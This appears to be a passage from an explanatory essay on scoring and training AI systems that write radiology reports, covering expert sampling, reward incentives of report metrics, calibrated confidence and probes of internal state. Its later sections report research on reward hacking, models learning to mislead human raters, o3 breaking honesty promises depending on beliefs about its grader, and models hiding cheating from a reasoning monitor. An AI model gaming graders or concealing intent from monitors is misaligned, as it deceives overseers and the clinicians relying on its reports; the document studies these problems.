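With five statements from each of 20 reports and a correlation of 0.1, the margin rises from 3.6 to about 4.2 points. Taking one statement from each of 100 reports avoids this, but the experts then have to look at 100 images instead of 20.

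### Checking the statements that match

The 88% estimate assumes every statement that agrees with the reference is true. But a match can also be a shared mistake or a stock phrase, like System A's "unchanged from prior". If the panel doesn't check matches, a system gets full credit for habits the panel should detect.

Suppose that the experts also check 100 of the 600 matched statements and find that 96 are true. The estimate becomes

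$$0.6 \times 0.96 + 0.4 \times 0.70 = 0.856$$

The margin of error has grown to 4.3 points, even though the experts checked twice as many statements, because the earlier calculation treated the matched statements as certain. Even if all 100 had been true, up to about 3% of the 600 could still be false.

That assumption accounted for most of the apparent efficiency of the first calculation. If the experts had ignored the reference and checked 200 of the 1,000 statements at random, the margin would have been 4.9 points. Sorting the statements by whether they matched the reference reduced it to 4.3 points. Random checking would need about 260 checks to reach that margin, so sorting avoided about 60 checks, a useful but modest reduction.

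### Sampling for omissions

A sample of a system's statements can't show what the system left out, so experts need a random sample of cases to measure omissions. They should list what each image shows before they read either report. The readers in the MAIRA-X study looked for omissions with the report in front of them, which is quicker but may draw their attention to the findings already in it.

In another invented example, experts list 300 true, reportable facts on 50 X-rays. The references contain 200 of them. The system reports 160 of those 200, so its recall against the references is 80%. It also reports 50 of the 100 facts missing from the references.

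| | All facts | Reported by the system | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the references | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Not in the references | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Total | 300 | 210 | 70% |

The true recall is 70%. Comparison with the references overstated it by ten points, because the facts that radiologists left out were also harder for the system to find. The researchers can then use the results from the 50 X-rays to correct the recall score for the whole test set. They should calculate the margin of error from the variation between X-rays, because the 300 facts are not independent.

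### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues published a general method for combining many cheap predictions with a few reliable labels, called prediction-powered inference. Let $f(x)$ be the cheap score for a statement $x$, and let $y$ be the expert verdict, which is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. With $N$ statements in total and a random sample of $n$ that experts have checked, the estimate is

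$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(x_i) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\bigl(y_j - f(x_j)\bigr)$$

The first term is the average initial score for all the statements. The second is the experts' score minus the initial score, averaged over the sample. If the sample is random, the second term corrects the first on average, even if the initial scores are poor.

In the example, $f(x)$ is 1 for a statement that matches the reference and 0 for one that doesn't, so the first term is 0.60. Suppose the experts check 250 statements chosen at random from all 1,000. They find 70 true statements that the reference lacks and six false statements that match it. Each of the 70 adds 1 to the second sum and each of the six subtracts 1, so the correction is 64/250, or 0.256, and the estimate is again 0.856.

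The estimate becomes less precise, though, if the score based on the reference is a poor predictor of the experts' verdicts. The margin of error is 6.1 points, compared with 4.4 if the researchers had ignored the reference and used only the 250 verdicts. It is larger because a score of 0 is a bad prediction for an unmatched statement when 70% of such statements are true. Predicting 0.96 for matched statements and 0.70 for unmatched ones reduces the margin to 4.1 points. A later version of the method uses the sample to decide how much weight to give the predictions, so a poor score has little effect on precision.

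A better predictor would save more work. If a model judge agreed with the experts on 95% of the statements and erred equally often in each direction, the same 250 verdicts would give a margin of about 2.8 points. Model judges are useful here even when they are biased, because the expert sample can be used to measure the bias and remove it.

The experts still have to agree on what they are measuring. In Afrasyab's study, GPT-5.5 passed 84% of the 200 answers. On the 50 that doctors also judged, its pass rate was 32 points above one independent clinician's and 14 points above the other's. The corrected pass rate is therefore 52% (95% interval 38% to 66%) by the stricter clinician's standard and 70% (58% to 80%) by the more lenient one's. A larger sample would narrow both intervals but wouldn't settle which clinician is right about how much uncertainty an answer should express.

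## What each kind of score teaches a trained model

Developers use scores to measure models and also to train them, usually by reinforcement learning. The model writes several reports on the same X-ray, software scores each one against the radiologist's report, and training makes the model more likely to write reports like those that scored highest. An expert panel can correct a biased score afterwards, but by then the bias has affected what the model writes.

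### When a statement raises the score

Suppose that a model gains 1 point for each statement that matches the reference, loses $k$ points for each one that doesn't, and gets 0 for leaving a statement out. If $p$ is the chance that a statement matches, making it is worth $p - k(1-p)$ points on average. This is positive when

$$p > \frac{k}{1+k}$$

With $k = 1$, the model scores best by stating anything that is more likely than not to be in the reference. Suppose it assigns a 95% probability to a patient having a slight effusion, but radiologists mention such effusions only 30% of the time. The chance of a match is 0.95 × 0.30, or 0.285. Reporting the effusion loses 0.43 points on average, so the model learns to leave it out. If 90% of references contain "unchanged from prior", writing that phrase gains 0.80 points on average, even when the model has no earlier film to compare.

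If a developer raises the penalty to reduce invented findings, the model still gains by writing the stock phrase until $k$ reaches 9. Lowering $k$ below 0.40 would make the model report the effusion, but it would also report a large pneumothorax that it considers only 30% likely, because radiologists almost always mention one. No value of $k$ makes the model report the near-certain effusion and leave out the doubtful pneumothorax.

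### The penalty implied by each metric

Most metrics have no explicit $k$, but their formulas imply one. Take F1, which is $2m/(s+r)$ for $m$ matches between $s$ statements and a reference of $r$ statements. Adding one more statement raises the expected score when

$$\frac{2(m+p)}{s+r+1} > \frac{2m}{s+r}, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{m}{s+r} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

GREEN counts omissions as errors, so stating a significant finding the report had left out adds a match and removes an error. A report with three matches and seven significant errors scores 0.30. Stating one omitted finding raises the score to 0.40, while adding a significant false finding lowers it only to 0.27. CRIMSON adds and subtracts the same weight, so $k = 1$ as long as the score is positive.

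| Score used as the reward | Chance of a match above which adding a finding helps |
|---|---|
| F1, for a report that scores 0.30 | 15% |
| F1, for a report that scores 0.90 | 45% |
| GREEN, with 3 matches and 7 errors | 21% |
| GREEN, with 9 matches and 1 error | 45% |
| CRIMSON | 50% |

To maximize its score, a weak model trained on F1 or GREEN should therefore report the slight effusion, which has a 28.5% chance of a match, and a strong one should leave it out. As models improve, these rewards push them closer to what radiologists usually mention.

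The low threshold for weak models fits the results in *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026). Lu, Yuan and colleagues rewarded a model mainly for its F1 on CheXbert's labels, which was 0.385 before training. Training raised precision from 0.441 to 0.493 and recall much more, from 0.386 to 0.614. The model had learned to report more findings, including less certain ones.

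In *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) made the trade-off between precision and recall adjustable. They rewarded the model with a weighted average of the two, varied the weight at random during training, and gave the model the weight as an input. When they later raised the weight on precision, the same model became more precise and found fewer abnormalities. F1 was highest with a weight of 0.3 on precision, where precision was 0.505 and recall 0.656. A hospital could choose high recall for screening and high precision for confirming a diagnosis. But the reward counts a finding the radiologist left blank as absent, so the model learns to balance two kinds of disagreement with the radiologist.

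Both sample reports that Chen and colleagues print contain the same five sentences, including "the lungs are clear". In one case, the reference also mentions scoliosis and an old collarbone deformity, which the model's report omits. Scoliosis isn't among CheXbert's labels, so the clinical part of the reward gave no credit for mentioning it.

### Rewards from a checker or a panel

If the reward depends on the patient's actual condition, $p$ becomes the chance that the statement is true. The effusion, which is 95% certain, is then worth reporting at any penalty below 19.

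Stock phrases need an additional rule. Suppose a grader can see the earlier film and marks "unchanged" correct whenever it is right, and 80% of patients are unchanged. At $k = 1$, a model with no earlier film gains 0.60 points on average by always writing the phrase. The reward discourages this guess only if the grader counts any comparison made without an earlier film as unsupported, even when it turns out to be right.

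In practice, the grader would often be another model. Let $t$ be the chance that a statement is true, $h$ the chance that the checking model approves a true statement, and $f$ the chance that it approves a false one. Then

$$p = th + (1-t)f$$

Suppose $h$ is 0.9 and $f$ is 0.6 for one kind of false finding, such as a lesion that the checker infers from the surrounding tissue. A finding of this kind with a 10% chance of being true gets approval 63% of the time, so at $k = 1$ the model learns to report it. Even if the checker is accurate on average, training favors the statements it wrongly approves. A higher penalty helps. RadRef's scoring rule is equivalent to $k = 3$, which requires a 75% chance of approval.

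The same formula applies to a human panel, except that the wording can change $f$. In another invented example, readers approve 95% of true statements, 10% of plainly worded false statements, and 60% of false statements that sound confident and specific. A claim with a 40% chance of being true gets approval 44% of the time in plain wording and 74% of the time in confident wording. At $k = 1$, the plain version loses 0.12 points on average and the confident version gains 0.48. Training on this score teaches the model to make doubtful claims about the patient sound certain, even though they are no more likely to be true.

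In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues reported an effect of this kind in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Training on human feedback made models more convincing to people with limited time, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which these people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages and by 18.3% on programming problems. Radiologists who list what they see before reading a report should be harder to persuade, but making the list takes more of their time for every report in the training run.

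### What happened when developers trained on report metrics

In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*, Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) trained the report-writing model RadVLM on four different rewards and scored each version with several metrics. Two of the rewards were BERTScore, which compares words by their meaning in context, and GLEU, a relative of BLEU. The scores below are on a scale of 0 to 100.

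| Reward | Average length in characters | RadGraph F1 | CheXbert F1 | GREEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 207 | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 |
| GLEU | 209 | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 |
| RadGraph F1 | 93 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 |

Training on RadGraph F1 cut the reports to less than half their length and lowered CheXbert F1 by 15 points. Gundersen and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising a training score in a way that defeats its purpose. Yet the other three rewards all raised RadGraph F1 more than training on it directly did. This may be partly because the model was trained on the "complete" version of RadGraph F1, while the table shows the more lenient "partial" version.

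These reports are shorter than the F1 threshold predicts. At a score of 0.19, any addition with a 10% chance of matching should raise the score. But a detailed sentence adds several entities and relations at once, and perhaps only the most standard sentences had much chance of matching the complete version.

*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) describes a different weakness in RadGraph F1. In its example, the reference describes a normal chest in four sentences. A readable report with much the same content scores 0.500, while a jumble of repeated keywords that begins "lungs lungs clear clear" scores 0.750. BLEU ranks them the other way round, giving the readable report 0.167 and the jumble 0.029.

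The model Guo and colleagues trained on RadGraph F1 doesn't seem to have written such jumbles. Its BLEU-4 score rose slightly, from 0.118 to 0.123, and its F1 for clinical labels rose from 0.474 to 0.480. Guo and colleagues had some protection that RadVLM lacked. They applied a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, periodically returned to the version that scored best on a range of metrics, and excluded very short reports from the training data. When they removed the penalty, training collapsed.

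Rewarding BLEU-4 worked better than rewarding RadGraph F1, and raised the F1 for clinical labels to 0.506, even though BLEU-4 only measures shared word sequences. The model wrote four reports per X-ray, and training used only how each compared with the other three. Before training, BLEU-4 and the clinical score placed a report on the same side of its group's average 76% of the time. Reports on the same X-ray that share more wording with the reference tend to share more of its findings too. Since both scores depend on the same reference, their agreement doesn't show that either one rewards findings the radiologist left out.

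Lu and colleagues tested a reward that covers only clinical labels. F1 for the labels rose from 0.385 to 0.514, but BLEU-4 fell from 0.094 to 0.046. Rewarding both labels and wording from the start gave an F1 of 0.510 and a BLEU-4 of 0.081. Rewarding the labels first and adding the wording reward later gave 0.516 and 0.097.

They conclude that a mixed reward makes the model sacrifice accuracy for style. The evidence is thin, because the difference between 0.510 and 0.514 could be chance. The fall in BLEU-4 is clearer, though a report can move away from radiologists' wording without becoming less accurate. A reward based on 14 labels also does not account for a finding's location or size. The final model's GREEN score was 0.258, lower than the 0.282 of EKAGen, an earlier system whose label F1 was only 0.397.

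**Length and GREEN.** In *CheXalign*, Hein, Chen and colleagues (2024) had a model called CheXagent write four reports on each X-ray, used GREEN to pick the best and worst, and trained the model to prefer the best. The preferred and rejected reports differed in average length by only 6.9%, but among the models trained this way, those with higher GREEN scores generally wrote longer reports.

GREEN's formula makes this unsurprising, since an additional match gains a weak model more than an additional error costs it. An additional statement that the grader considers clinically insignificant costs nothing. Hein and colleagues therefore propose a version that controls for length:

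$$\text{length-controlled GREEN} = \frac{\text{GREEN}}{\max(\text{length relative to the reference},\ 1)}$$

The correction removes padding but also penalizes completeness. In the running example, System B writes ten true statements and the reference has seven. If all statements are equally long, B's GREEN score falls from 0.60 to 0.42, while A's stays at 1.00. In the emergency department Lim and colleagues studied, radiologists' reports had a median length of five words. Against a reference of that length, a perfect 20-word report would lose three quarters of its score.

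### The empty-report test

A simple way to look for an incentive to say too little is to compare a real system's reports with empty ones. Schwartz and colleagues did this with MAIRA-2 on 150 X-rays, counting each tie as half a win.

| Metric | How often the empty report beat MAIRA-2's |
|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 1.0% |
| RadGraph F1 | 6.7% |
| GREEN | 10.7% |
| CheXbert F1 | 21.0% |
| RadRef | 30.7% |
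| CRIMSON | 54.7% |
| BERTScore | 90.7% |

Almost any text beats an empty report under BLEU-4, because the empty report shares no words with the reference, so a low figure doesn't show that a metric is good. A high figure can sometimes be reasonable. When a radiologist reports nothing abnormal, the empty report gets full marks under CRIMSON, and MAIRA-2 can at best tie. When there are abnormalities, the empty report gets 0, and MAIRA-2 scores below 0 if its false findings outweigh its matches. A report that is mostly wrong arguably should lose to a blank one. But 90.7% is hard to defend, because MAIRA-2's reports are surely more useful than no report in most of those cases.

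The test also doesn't predict what training will do. When Gundersen and colleagues trained RadVLM with BERTScore as the reward, its reports kept their length, even though BERTScore favors the empty report most often. The reports shrank when the reward was RadGraph F1, which rarely favors the empty report. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce reports that the model writes during training, so a model that starts with full-length reports may never write a blank one and be rewarded for it.

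A negative RadRef score means that saying nothing would have been better than giving the report. In a larger set of 500 X-rays, 26.0% of MAIRA-2's reports and 23.4% of the radiologists' own reports had negative scores. No expert reviewed these cases, so the radiologists' negative scores could come from their own errors or from the checking model's. If the checking model caused many of them, a model trained on RadRef would learn to leave out things that radiologists had correctly reported.

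Schwartz and colleagues also tested RadRef with and without a separate category for silence. RadRef scored the radiologist's report higher than MAIRA-2's in 66.5% of comparisons with the category and 48.6% without it.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests that ask factual questions give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Wrong answers therefore carry no penalty ($k = 0$), and guessing is worthwhile whenever the guess could be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) argues that this helps explain why models confidently state falsehoods. Most leading benchmarks grade this way, and developers want their models to do well on them.

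OpenAI illustrated the argument with two of its models on SimpleQA. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The older o4-mini declined only 1%, got 24% right and 75% wrong. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly better. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $k$ points, the scores per 100 questions are $22 - 26k$ and $24 - 75k$, so GPT-5-thinking-mini scores higher whenever $k$ is above about 0.04.

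Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the instructions. The grader tells the model to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, and deducts $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. The formula is the threshold rule from earlier, solved for $k$. A model that follows the instruction honestly gets the highest expected score.

Scoring with a confidence threshold works only if the answer key is sound. If 18% of the keys are wrong, as the organizers' review of Humanity's Last Exam suggested, and the model can't tell which, even an answer it is certain of has only an 82% chance of matching the key. If answering raises the expected score only when that chance is above 90%, the model scores highest by declining every question.

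Leaving a finding out of a report is different from writing "I don't know", because a doctor may assume that the radiologist or the system looked for it and found nothing. A model that learns to leave out every finding below a threshold therefore hides its doubts. If the model states how confident it is, the doctor can decide what to do with a finding that is 40% likely.

### Rewarding stated confidence

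Training a model to state its confidence requires a reward that it can't increase by exaggerating. A proper scoring rule has this property. Let $q$ be the stated confidence and let $s$ be 1 if the statement turns out correct and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic rule gives

$$R = s\log q + (1-s)\log(1-q)$$

If a model states a probability $q$ of being correct and the true chance is $p$, its expected reward is $p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q)$. The slope with respect to $q$ is $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = p$, where the reward is highest. If the true chance is 0.70, stating 0.70 gives an average reward of −0.61, stating 0.50 gives −0.69 and stating 0.99 gives −1.39. The Brier score, on which RadRef is based, is also a proper scoring rule.

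*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2026) applied the logarithmic rule to a small version of MedGemma. Its method, ConRad, trains the model to add a confidence from 0 to 10 after each report or each sentence. Training adjusts only the confidence, so the reports should stay about as good as before.

Before training, the model was overconfident. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and measured correctness, was 0.642 for whole reports. ConRad reduced it to 0.106. For single sentences, the error fell less, from 0.438 to 0.239.

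The sentence scores helped identify supported sentences, but not reliably. The references supported 42% of all 6,317 sentences, 56% of the 2,106 with a confidence of at least 8, and 64% of those with a confidence of 10, of which there were only 53. Deleting every sentence below 10 would also have cut the GREEN score from 0.262 to 0.097, so Bani-Harouni and colleagues recommend flagging doubtful sentences for a radiologist rather than deleting them.

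These percentages measure agreement with the reference, and so does the reward. For whole reports, $s$ is the GREEN score, which ranges from 0 to 1. For sentences, $s$ is 1 if the radiologist's report supports the finding. The scoring rule therefore trains the model to predict whether the radiologist wrote the same thing. The slight effusion from earlier is 95% likely to be real but has a 28.5% chance of a match, so a perfectly trained model would give it a confidence of 3 out of 10 and give "Unchanged from prior" a 9. A doctor who reads these numbers as chances of being true would trust the stock phrase more than an effusion that is very likely real.

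A small clinical check suggests that this distortion was modest for ConRad's reports. Three raters scored every sentence in 50 reports. The untrained model's confidence had an error of 0.537 against the raters' average scores and 0.642 against GREEN. Since the model was overconfident in both comparisons, the raters apparently scored the reports only a little higher than GREEN did. ConRad's error against the raters was 0.099.

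But a model can have low error if it gives nearly the right average, even if it can't tell good reports from bad ones. The correlation between ConRad's confidence and the raters' scores was only 0.268, up from 0.069 for the untrained model. The distortion should also grow as models improve, because more of their unmatched statements will be true.

The remedy is to keep the scoring rule but take $s$ from a radiologist's verdict on the image or from a CT scan. The rule then rewards an accurate estimate of whether the finding is real. Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained the report-level version on 3,000 reports and the sentence-level version on 1,500. Having radiologists judge that many would be expensive but possible.

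### Learning what the grader wants

A model can learn a grader's preferences without representing the grader. For example, the fact that short reports scored well is enough to explain why RadVLM writes them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests the more specific possibility that a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

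If the grader rewards honesty, an honest model and a model that seeks the grader's approval behave the same way, so it is hard to tell them apart by observation. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and company leaders who value honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers used training instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might recognize a test and answer accordingly.

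They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could complete only by breaking a promise to be honest with a supervisor. The models came from two stages of a reinforcement learning run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without any safety training.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward task completion | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward honesty |
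|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Late in training, the model could be very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believed about the grader. These beliefs also affected harmless choices of coding style. Across 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader against users and developers as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between tests. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and developers, changed much less.

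Training a model to cheat made its behavior depend more on what it believed about the grader. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat on tests to get a higher reward. Changing its beliefs about the grader shifted its behavior by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

The percentages for broken promises depend partly on the method. At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before, probably because all the documents discussed honesty. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone. The models also lacked the safety training a released model would have. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such training may not remove the problem, because a model that predicts the grader correctly gets full reward, so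 the training has nothing to correct.

A model of this kind that wrote X-ray reports would include what it expected the grader to reward. If the grader used radiologists' reports as references, the model would do best as a human simulator, which predicts what a person would write instead of reporting what it has worked out. A better grader would improve the model's reports only where the model expected that grader to check.

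Penalizing bad behavior can also teach a model to stop mentioning it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model on coding tasks in which it could cheat, and penalized it when a second model saw signs of cheating in its written reasoning. After enough of this training, the model still often cheated but no longer wrote that it intended to. They therefore recommend against putting strong training pressure on a model's written reasoning. Developers who counted only the cheating the model admitted would have overestimated how much the penalty had helped.

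## Whether the output reports what the model holds

A model that writes "small left pleural effusion" may be reporting what it inferred from the X-ray, or it may be predicting what a radiologist would write. If the statement is true, a grader who checks whether statements are true will give it the same mark in either case. But a model is honest only if its statements match what it represents as true. The difference shows up in findings that radiologists tend to leave out, because a model would mention them if it were reporting its own inferences but not if it were predicting a radiologist's report.

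### Eliciting latent knowledge

The problem of getting a model to report what it has worked out is known as eliciting latent knowledge, after a report of that name from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The report's example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the AI, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans whose forecast video looks good. Some plans would tamper with the camera or replace the diamond with a fake. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, but people who see only the video can't detect it.

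The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly when people can't follow what happened. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

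If people are right about every training case, the two reporters give the same answers and get the same scores. They differ only when the camera has misled people. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

Better training data only partly solves this problem. Christiano and colleagues consider having one person plan the tampering and label the result, since the planner knows what happened even if an observer would be fooled. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would then fail in training, but one that simulates a very careful observer, who checks for every trick a human planner could think of, would pass. That reporter would still give wrong answers about tampering that no human could understand.

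The same ambiguity exists in X-ray reporting. System A in the running example behaves like a simulator of the radiologist who wrote the reference. System B looks like a direct translator, but its ten true statements could also come from simulating a more thorough radiologist.

### When the reference leaves things out

Christiano and colleagues mostly set aside human mistakes in the training data, because the problem is already hard without them. They note that any such mistake favors the human simulator, which copies it. Radiology reports contain many omissions, so the honest model scores worse than the simulator instead of tying with it.

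Suppose that 50 of 1,000 patients have a large effusion and another 50 have a slight one. Radiologists mention 45 of the large effusions and 15 of the slight ones, and never report one that isn't there. An honest model that detects all 100 disagrees with the reports about 5 large and 35 slight effusions, so it agrees with them on 96% of patients. A simulator that has learned only the radiologists' general habit reports the large effusions and leaves out the slight ones, which are half the total. It disagrees with the reports about 5 large and 15 slight effusions, so it agrees with them on 98% of patients.

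This depends on the omissions being predictable. If radiologists left out 40% of effusions at random, the best prediction for any effusion would still be that the report mentions it. The simulator would then report all 100, as the honest model does, and both would score 96%.

Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They call an evaluator's mistake learnable if the model's best guess about the evaluator's answer differs from its best guess about the truth. The slight effusion from the previous section is an example, since the model is 95% sure that it is real but gives it only a 28.5% chance of being in the reference. When an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every model that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest. Real models don't reach the highest possible reward, so they may be more honest than the theorem implies, but further training on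 the same references moves them toward dishonesty.

### Why correct feedback is not enough

Developers could try to remove this pressure by training only on cases where the grader is right. The main theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* concerns this situation, and the earlier weather reporter example shows the difficulty.

Suppose an AI's developers see the same measurements as it does and reward answers that match their own conclusions. During training, every instrument works and the developers' conclusions are always right. An honest AI that gives its best guess about the weather earns full reward, but so does one that predicts what the developers would conclude, so training doesn't favor either. Later the wind gauge jams at zero, and the AI learns of this but the developers don't. The honest AI now answers that a wind is probably blowing, while the other answers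 that there is none.

Friedl and colleagues prove that training can produce the simulator under these conditions:

- The reward depends on whether the model's answer matches the evaluator's best guess.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes during training, but would make some in other situations.
- The training process is indifferent between models that earn full reward in training, meaning that it could produce any of them.

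In training, telling the truth and matching the evaluator require the same answers. A model that always aims to match the evaluator therefore also earns full reward, and a training process that doesn't favor either goal may produce it.

The theorem generously assumes that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, that every question is about the value of one of them, and that the model is never mistaken about what it observes. A real model might instead track patterns in an image that don't correspond to "consolidation" or any other medical term. It would then be unclear what counts as an honest answer to a question about consolidation.

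The theorem depends mostly on the assumption of indifference. Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others, and the theorem doesn't give the probability that they will find the simulator. It rules out a guarantee of success, but a method could still work if it favors honest models for some other reason or uses the model's internal state as well as its answers.

Researchers have struggled to find a method that reliably favors honesty. Penalizing complicated reporters may not work, because Christiano and colleagues show that the simulator could be simpler than the direct translator. Their example is a world made of tiny cells, in which people see only large objects. A direct translator needs the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, while a simulator needs only people's rules for how objects behave. As the objects grow, the patterns can become more complicated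 than the rules.

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for other ideas, and 32 of 197 proposals won. Its *ELK prize results* describes the main families of proposals and a way each could fail. One idea was to reward answers that change when the predictor's internal state changes but the video doesn't, since a human simulator would give the same answer both times. But a simulator could use the internal state to pick randomly among answers a person would find plausible. Another idea was to reward answers that help a second AI with some task, but a dishonest reporter could then hide useful information in its choice of words.

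These counterexamples show that a method can fail, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they find one plausible case where it fails, because they want methods that still work for AI systems much more capable than people.

Scoring rules that reward accurate confidence don't avoid the problem either. Friedl and colleagues point out that these rules give a model an incentive to be honest when someone applies them. Eliciting latent knowledge also requires the model to stay honest when nobody is scoring its answers.

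### Reading a CT model's internal state

Since the theorem concerns feedback on a model's answers, researchers also look inside the model. *SelfCue* (Liang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines the internals of a system that writes reports on chest CT scans. An image encoder turns the scan into numerical vectors, and a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, turns these into text. The researchers trained probes, small classifiers that read a fact from a model's internal activations, to detect 18 abnormalities at different stages of this process.

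They measured the results by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen scan with an abnormality gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. To score the written reports the same way, they used RadBERT, a program that reads a report and gives a probability for each abnormality.

| Stage | Average AUROC over 18 abnormalities |
|---|---|
| Output of the image encoder | 0.848 |
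| Layers of the language model | 0.839 to 0.848 |
| Written report | 0.739 |

The drop therefore occurs when the language model turns its internal state into words. The drop was 0.100 with a different image encoder and 0.112 with a different language model, so it isn't specific to one system. Liang and colleagues conclude that the system already holds the information its report omits.

They then tried to get the missing findings into the report. A probe first lists the abnormalities it considers likely, and the system puts this list in the prompt. For each word (or part of a word), a version of the language model trained to use such lists runs twice, with and without the list. If $\ell$ is the score that the model gives to a possible next word, SelfCue chooses the word with the highest value of

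$$\ell_{\text{with list}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{with list}} - \ell_{\text{without list}})$$

With $\alpha = 0$, the list is just part of the prompt. Liang and colleagues used $\alpha = 1$, which exaggerates whatever difference the list makes. If the probe finds nothing, they set $\alpha$ back to 0.

| | Original system | List in the prompt | SelfCue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.509 | 0.590 | 0.577 |
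| Recall | 0.338 | 0.365 | 0.452 |
| F1 | 0.395 | 0.430 | 0.481 |
| AUROC | 0.739 | 0.762 | 0.775 |
| GREEN | 0.466 | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| Abnormalities mentioned per scan | 2.37 | 2.01 | 2.40 |

Each scan had an average of 3.43 of the 18 abnormalities. The 2.4 mentions in the bottom row include false ones, so the reports correctly identified fewer than 2.4 of these on average. The original system and SelfCue mention about the same number, so SelfCue improves the reports mainly by mentioning different abnormalities. The largest gains in F1 were for the rarest abnormalities.

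Liang and colleagues report that SelfCue closes about 60% of the gap, measured by the F1 that each method would reach with the best threshold for each abnormality. Measured by AUROC, it closes only about a third (0.036 of 0.109). They first chose the settings on the same scans they used for the results, but the gains were similar when they repeated the work with settings chosen on separate scans.

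SelfCue also copies the probe's mistakes. When the probe correctly listed an abnormality, the report mentioned it 90% of the time. When the probe listed one that wasn't there, the report still mentioned it 86% of the time. When the probe missed an abnormality, the report mentioned it 2% of the time, down from 15% with the original system. In one case, SelfCue added a consolidation that the original system had left out, but still omitted a hiatal hernia that the probe had missed.

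Some of this dependence disappeared when the researchers trained a new model on SelfCue's reports without showing it the lists. The new model's F1 was 0.462, and it mentioned 11% of the abnormalities that the probe had missed. It wrote reports on all 1,564 test scans in 71 seconds, compared with 6.3 hours for SelfCue.

### Whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so these results aren't enough to show that the model knows about an abnormality but doesn't report it. The original CT scan contains all the information too, and a scan has no beliefs. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions that an internal state should meet before we call it a belief, including that the model uses it.

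SelfCue gives little evidence of such use. A probe on the image encoder's output, before the language model processes it, worked as well as one on the language model's own layers. Replacing one with the other during report writing changed no measure by more than 0.008. The language model may pass along the encoder's information without interpreting it. The success of the decoding method also doesn't show that the model already believed the listed findings, because it writes false listed findings almost as readily as true ones. Replacing the probe's list with the correct labels raised F1 to 0.869, which suggests that the model is good at writing the findings it is given.

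A probe can give one scan a score of 0.55 and another 0.90, while a report may describe both in the same words. Even an honest report therefore loses some AUROC. Suppose that a model's internal scores for scans with and without an abnormality follow two bell curves of equal width, with an AUROC of 0.848. If the model reports the abnormality whenever the score is above the midpoint between the curves, it is right about 77% of the scans in each group, and its yes/no answers have an AUROC of 0.77. With a higher threshold, at which it reports the abnormality in only 5% of the scans without it, the model detects 42% of the real cases and the AUROC falls to 0.69. The measured 0.739 lies between these figures, so the drop in AUROC alone is weak evidence that the model left out anything it believed.

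This calculation is only a rough guide, because RadBERT's probabilities can vary with a report's wording. Liang and colleagues also make a fairer comparison by requiring the probe to give yes/no answers too. Coarseness can't explain the whole gap, because the probe still had higher precision than the original system (0.574 compared with 0.509) and higher recall (0.491 compared with 0.338) while listing a similar number of abnormalities per scan (2.54 compared with 2.37).

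Training may explain some of the rest. The probe learned only to detect these 18 abnormalities, while the language model learned to reproduce whole reports, which contain about ten findings each by GREEN's count. This narrower training could make the probe more accurate with the same information, even if the language model reports every abnormality it detects.

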